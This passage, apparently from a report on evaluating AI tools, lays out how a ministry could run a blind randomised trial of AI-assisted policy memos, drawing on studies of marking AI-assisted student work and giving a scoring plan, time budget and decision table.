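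Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should aim for rich description instead of a single test of whether AI helped. They recommend dividing the task into stages, letting people attempt a later stage even if they failed an earlier one, and recording the number and kind of mistakes at each. Several observers should independently note what people do, not what they seem to feel. The researchers consider these observations as important as the measured results. While preparing the study, for example, they noticed that one version of the AI kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

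This is a good reason to watch people closely while keeping the blind test. Observers can see who is using the AI, and one memorable mistake can bias their view of a whole group. In the laboratory, an instrument confirmed the final result, so nobody's opinion of AI could affect it. A ministry has no such instrument for memos, so the blind score is more valuable there.

### Scoring the checking and the defence of the work

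Universities face a similar problem when they mark work that students may do with AI. Gogovi (2026), in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, describes a course at Lehigh University that marks major assignments on four criteria:

- the quality of the work itself
- whether the student independently confirmed the facts, citations and statistics
- whether the student documented what the AI contributed
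- whether the student can explain and defend every part of it

Students hand in a log of their prompts, the AI's answers, the checks they made and the errors they found. Weekly assignments with these logs count for 60% of the grade and the final literature review for 25%. After the course, students reported more confidence in spotting invented sources, but that doesn't show whether the rubric identifies the students who actually check the AI's answers.

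A trial would need to change the third criterion, because only people with AI can meet it. Asking everyone to state where each claim came from would treat both arms alike. The fourth criterion can be scored blind if an interviewer who has read only the memo asks each analyst the same questions, such as why the towns without a subsidy are a fair comparison, and the analyst agrees not to mention any tools.

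*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where about 70 computing educators discussed such methods. Participants said that oral exams are hard to run for large classes, and that a poor answer may come from weak communication as much as weak understanding. The second objection is serious when grading a student but less so in a trial, because random assignment spreads good and bad speakers across both arms.

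However, a good explanation can't replace examining the product. In one course with 700 students, the instructor graded a written explanation and a short video instead of the code. Many of the videos showed real thought, but the code was poor and clearly fell short of the specification, and more students than before failed the supervised tests.

### A plan for 120 memos

The ministry can combine these methods in one study. Sixty analysts each write two memos, one about buses and one about housing.

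1. Every analyst writes a short memo without AI. A computer then assigns thirty of them to the AI arm.
2. Each analyst writes the two main memos in 75 minutes each, half of them starting with buses. Everyone uses the same editor on a ministry laptop, which saves drafts and searches and blocks chatbots in the unassisted arm.
3. Two raters score each memo blind, after the same clean-up and with the same rule for disagreements as before.
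4. After the clerk locks the scores, the raters guess which memos had AI help.
5. A program counts the wrong figures that analysts introduced, corrected and passed on. Two people outside the rating panel read the records of twenty random memos from each arm.
6. A week later, every analyst takes the planted-error test, with its random "AI" and "colleague" labels.
7. The analysts keep to their arms for six months and then write another short memo without AI. Raters score the early and late short memos together.

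The planted errors come after the main memos because they would put the analysts on their guard. If a main memo takes 15 minutes to score, a guess 5, a short memo 10 and a record 45, the readers need 180 hours in total:

60 (blind scores) + 20 (guesses) + 60 (records) + 40 (short memos) = 180

Output-only scoring would take a third of that. The analysts' own time comes on top.

The study will still be imprecise. If the variances match those in the earlier rating-panel example, and half of the real variation between memos comes from the analysts and half from how well each topic suits its analyst, the standard error of the difference between the arms is 0.26 points. The study would therefore reliably detect a gain of about 0.7 points but would probably miss one of 0.3. Having 120 analysts write one memo each would lower the standard error only to 0.22.

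The ministry should therefore name the difference in blind scores as its main result before it starts, so that nobody can promote a more flattering number from the logs afterwards. It should also list the findings that would stop the purchase whatever the scores, such as analysts pasting confidential contracts into the tool. The other measures inform different decisions:

| Measure | Decision it can support | When the ministry can leave it out |
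|---|---|---|
| Blind scores | Whether the AI improves these memos enough to pay for it | An answer key can do the scoring |
| Guess test | Whether to correct the blind scores for suspicion of AI | Raters have almost no room for opinion |
| Counts from drafts | How much time for checking to protect when deadlines tighten | Errors are cheap and soon come to light |
| Process panel | What to teach analysts and which uses to forbid | The tool can't reach anything confidential, and nobody plans any training |
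| Planted errors | Which kinds of error need a second reader | A program can check everything that matters |
| Unaided retest | Whether to schedule practice without AI | Nobody will need the skill if the AI fails |

Output-only scoring is enough when all of the last four conditions hold, as they might for routine replies to letters about lost property. For a memo used to decide whether a town keeps its buses, probably none of them holds. If the ministry can add only one measure for such memos, it should choose the counts from drafts, which take little time and cover every memo in both arms.
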